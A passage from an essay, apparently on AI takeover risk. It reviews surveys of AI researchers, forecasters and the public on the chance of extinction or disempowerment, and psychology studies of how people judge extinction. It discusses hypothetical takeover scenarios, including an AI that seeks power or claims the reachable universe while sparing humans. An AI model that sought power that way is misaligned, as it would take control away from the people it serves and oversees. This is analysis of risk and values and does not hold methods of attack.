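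The most important numbers have no such basis. Nobody has observed the end of a technological civilisation, so the 20% risk per century is a judgement about dangers that are mostly new. The 5% loss under a world government and the scores of 10 and 2 for the human and AI futures are illustrative. Soares describes his probabilities as quick guesses. MacAskill gives more argument for his estimate of Flourishing, but others who have thought just as hard could reasonably give a very different one.

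MacAskill and Trammell consider values for Flourishing from 1% to 50% reasonable. If an AI's future were worth nothing, the loss from its takeover would therefore be between 1% and 50% of the best feasible value. More precise counts of stars would not narrow this fiftyfold range.

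## Surveys: what experts expect and what the public judges bad

Nobody can measure how likely an AI takeover is, or how good the future would be without one, so researchers survey people instead. They have mostly asked AI specialists and forecasters what they expect, and members of the public what they would count as a loss.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In autumn 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. Of the people contacted, 15% took part.

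Respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. Nearly all of them also answered a more general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
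|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| They do so within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. If we think each respondent is equally likely to be right, we should use the mean to calculate expected value. For the first question, the mean is more than three times the median.

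The third row is odd because its figure should be no higher than the first row's. If people lose control of an advanced AI and it kills everyone, AI advances have caused extinction, so this outcome also counts under the first wording. Mentioning a specific way for the disaster to happen probably made it seem more likely. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent.

Other changes of wording had much larger effects. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but in every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples.

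There is fairly good evidence that the survey's result does not come from worried researchers being keener to take part. Grace says in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given the social effects of very advanced AI little or no thought also gave a median of 5%. We still don't know what the 85% who did not respond would have said.

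Survey results can depend on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard who answered a slightly altered version of the first question before the event.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were still to come. In 2023, respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those, and the computer-checked proof that Williams described, which Alpöge found with Claude, came in November 2026, three years after the survey. The forecast was much too slow, but we can't tell from that whether respondents also underestimated the danger.

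### Two disasters in one question

Suppose two researchers both answer 10%. One thinks there is a 9% chance that AI kills everyone and a 1% chance that people survive but are disempowered. The other thinks the chances are 1% and 9%. The survey records the same answer for both, so we can't use it to work out how likely researchers think it is that humanity will survive but lose its potential.

We also can't find the probability of disempowerment alone by subtracting other people's estimates of extinction from the survey's total. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes a similar figure from Neel Nanda of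 Google DeepMind. Subtracting 10% from the survey's median of 5% would give disempowerment a negative probability. We would need the same people to estimate both outcomes.

Even a separate figure for disempowerment would not quite measure the risk of lost potential, because the loss also depends on what the AI does with its power. The first version of the question also covers disasters that people cause with obedient AI, such as a war or an engineered virus. The version about humans being unable to control AI comes closer to misalignment.

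Grace and colleagues did ask about some of the behaviour in Bostrom's scenario. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of the survey's eleven traits that the median respondent considered less likely than not. In infrastructure profusion the AI has both traits, because gaining power is its unexpected way of achieving its goal.

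### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people died within five years.

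If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put this risk at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, the figures rise to 5% and 10%. Much of the disagreement about risk may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

Because these forecasts count deaths, they would include a disaster that killed 10% of humanity but left more than seven billion people alive, probably with a good chance of rebuilding, and leave out an AI that took over the reachable universe without killing anyone. The panel also gave about a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid. That is relevant to permanent dictatorship, but most authoritarian governments so far have not been permanent.

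Another project, reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group whose median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly accurate. Three quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy is a reason to take their views on progress seriously, but predicting next year's test scores is a different skill from predicting what a superintelligence would do.

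Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which group is right. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to check the forecasts. If it doesn't, the result will favour the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.25, because they gave it a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%.

Researchers' worries and policy preferences are easier to find out, but they are not probability estimates. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which over 4,000 researchers answered an open question about what worried them most, and concludes that existential risk was not their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about false information, which is already spreading. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers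 sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports another survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though they might want this for many reasons besides extinction.

The public is worried too. In September 2026 the polling company Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. A "moderate" risk could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. Like the researchers' question, "destroy humanity" also leaves unclear whether anyone would survive.

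### Parfit's three outcomes

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the war that kills everyone ends human history.

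Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and reduced the death toll in the middle case to 80% to make recovery more plausible. With about eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. If only these deaths count, the first difference is four times the second. But if the survivors would recover and extinction would prevent another 10^16 lives, Bostrom's lowest figure, the second difference is more than a million times the first.

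Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who put "no catastrophe" first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. The table shows how many of them chose the second difference. Schubert and colleagues describe these people as finding extinction "uniquely bad". The last column covers people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version of the question | British adults (1,251) | American adults (855) | Oxford students (196) | Existential risk supporters (71) |
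|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survival leads to a long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

"The Psychology of Existential Risk" tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity than between that catastrophe and one that kills everyone. Most participants answered as he predicted. When the victims were zebras, far more participants judged the step from near-extinction to extinction to be the greater difference, which suggests that sympathy for the dead normally dominates people's judgments. Replacing death with sterilisation had a similar effect in the British sample, but the change in the American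 sample was not statistically significant. The largest change came when participants were told that, if humanity survived, its future would be free of war, crime and sadness.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people tend to neglect the long term unless someone draws their attention to it. Part of the change may have another explanation. The plain version doesn't mention whether the survivors recover, so someone who cares about the distant future but expects 80% deaths to ruin civilisation for good could reasonably think the first difference greater. The reminder describes recovery as possible, and the very good future version presents it as a fact. That version also adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so the promise of happiness may not account for the whole effect.

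The percentages also leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes differently. That excluded about a third of the 99 Oxford students who saw the plain version, so the 37% in the table is only 24 students.

Still, people seem to think the quality of the future matters. In a separate American sample of 183, those who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse. On average, though, participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and they were close to neutral on whether adding a happy person makes the world better. Bostrom's largest sums depend on the assumption that it does.

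### Bad, but not the first priority

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans and Chinese people about extinction from any cause. In each of three samples, between 66% and 70% said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Most of the others thought it neither good nor bad. Respondents' median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China.

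People gave extinction risk lower priority when they ranked it against other issues. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. In another, people ranked it sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. When Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the highest priority, the median American answer was 30%.

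The researchers then tried to change participants' minds. Some first considered the possible death of everyone in a city of a million people, which made the scale of human extinction easier to see. The median probability they required fell from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no higher priority when they compared it directly with other issues. A short course in expected value didn't raise its priority either.

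People may not have worked out what their own values imply, or they may not accept that priorities should be set by multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This gives some support to the first explanation, but careful reasoners can share a mistake. Most people once accepted slavery, so a survey majority can't settle what is valuable. Surveys are better evidence of what people value, which is what the human-standards claim concerns.

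These surveys are less informative about successors. In Schubert and colleagues' extinction outcome, nobody replaces humanity, so we can't tell from the answers what people would think of a flourishing AI civilisation. Coleman and colleagues' participants' main reasons for thinking extinction bad included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. An AI civilisation that preserved human knowledge might partly address the first concern, but not necessarily the other two.

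These experiments also don't test the case of the comfortable survivors, in which an AI takes the reachable universe but lets people live well on Earth. Sterilisation comes closest, because nobody dies in the catastrophe, but it still ends the human race. A direct test would compare two futures in which people on Earth live equally well, but their descendants can settle other stars in only one. The very good future that persuaded most participants has no war, no crime and much less suffering, but its description doesn't mention space, so an AI could provide everything described while keeping every other star for itself.
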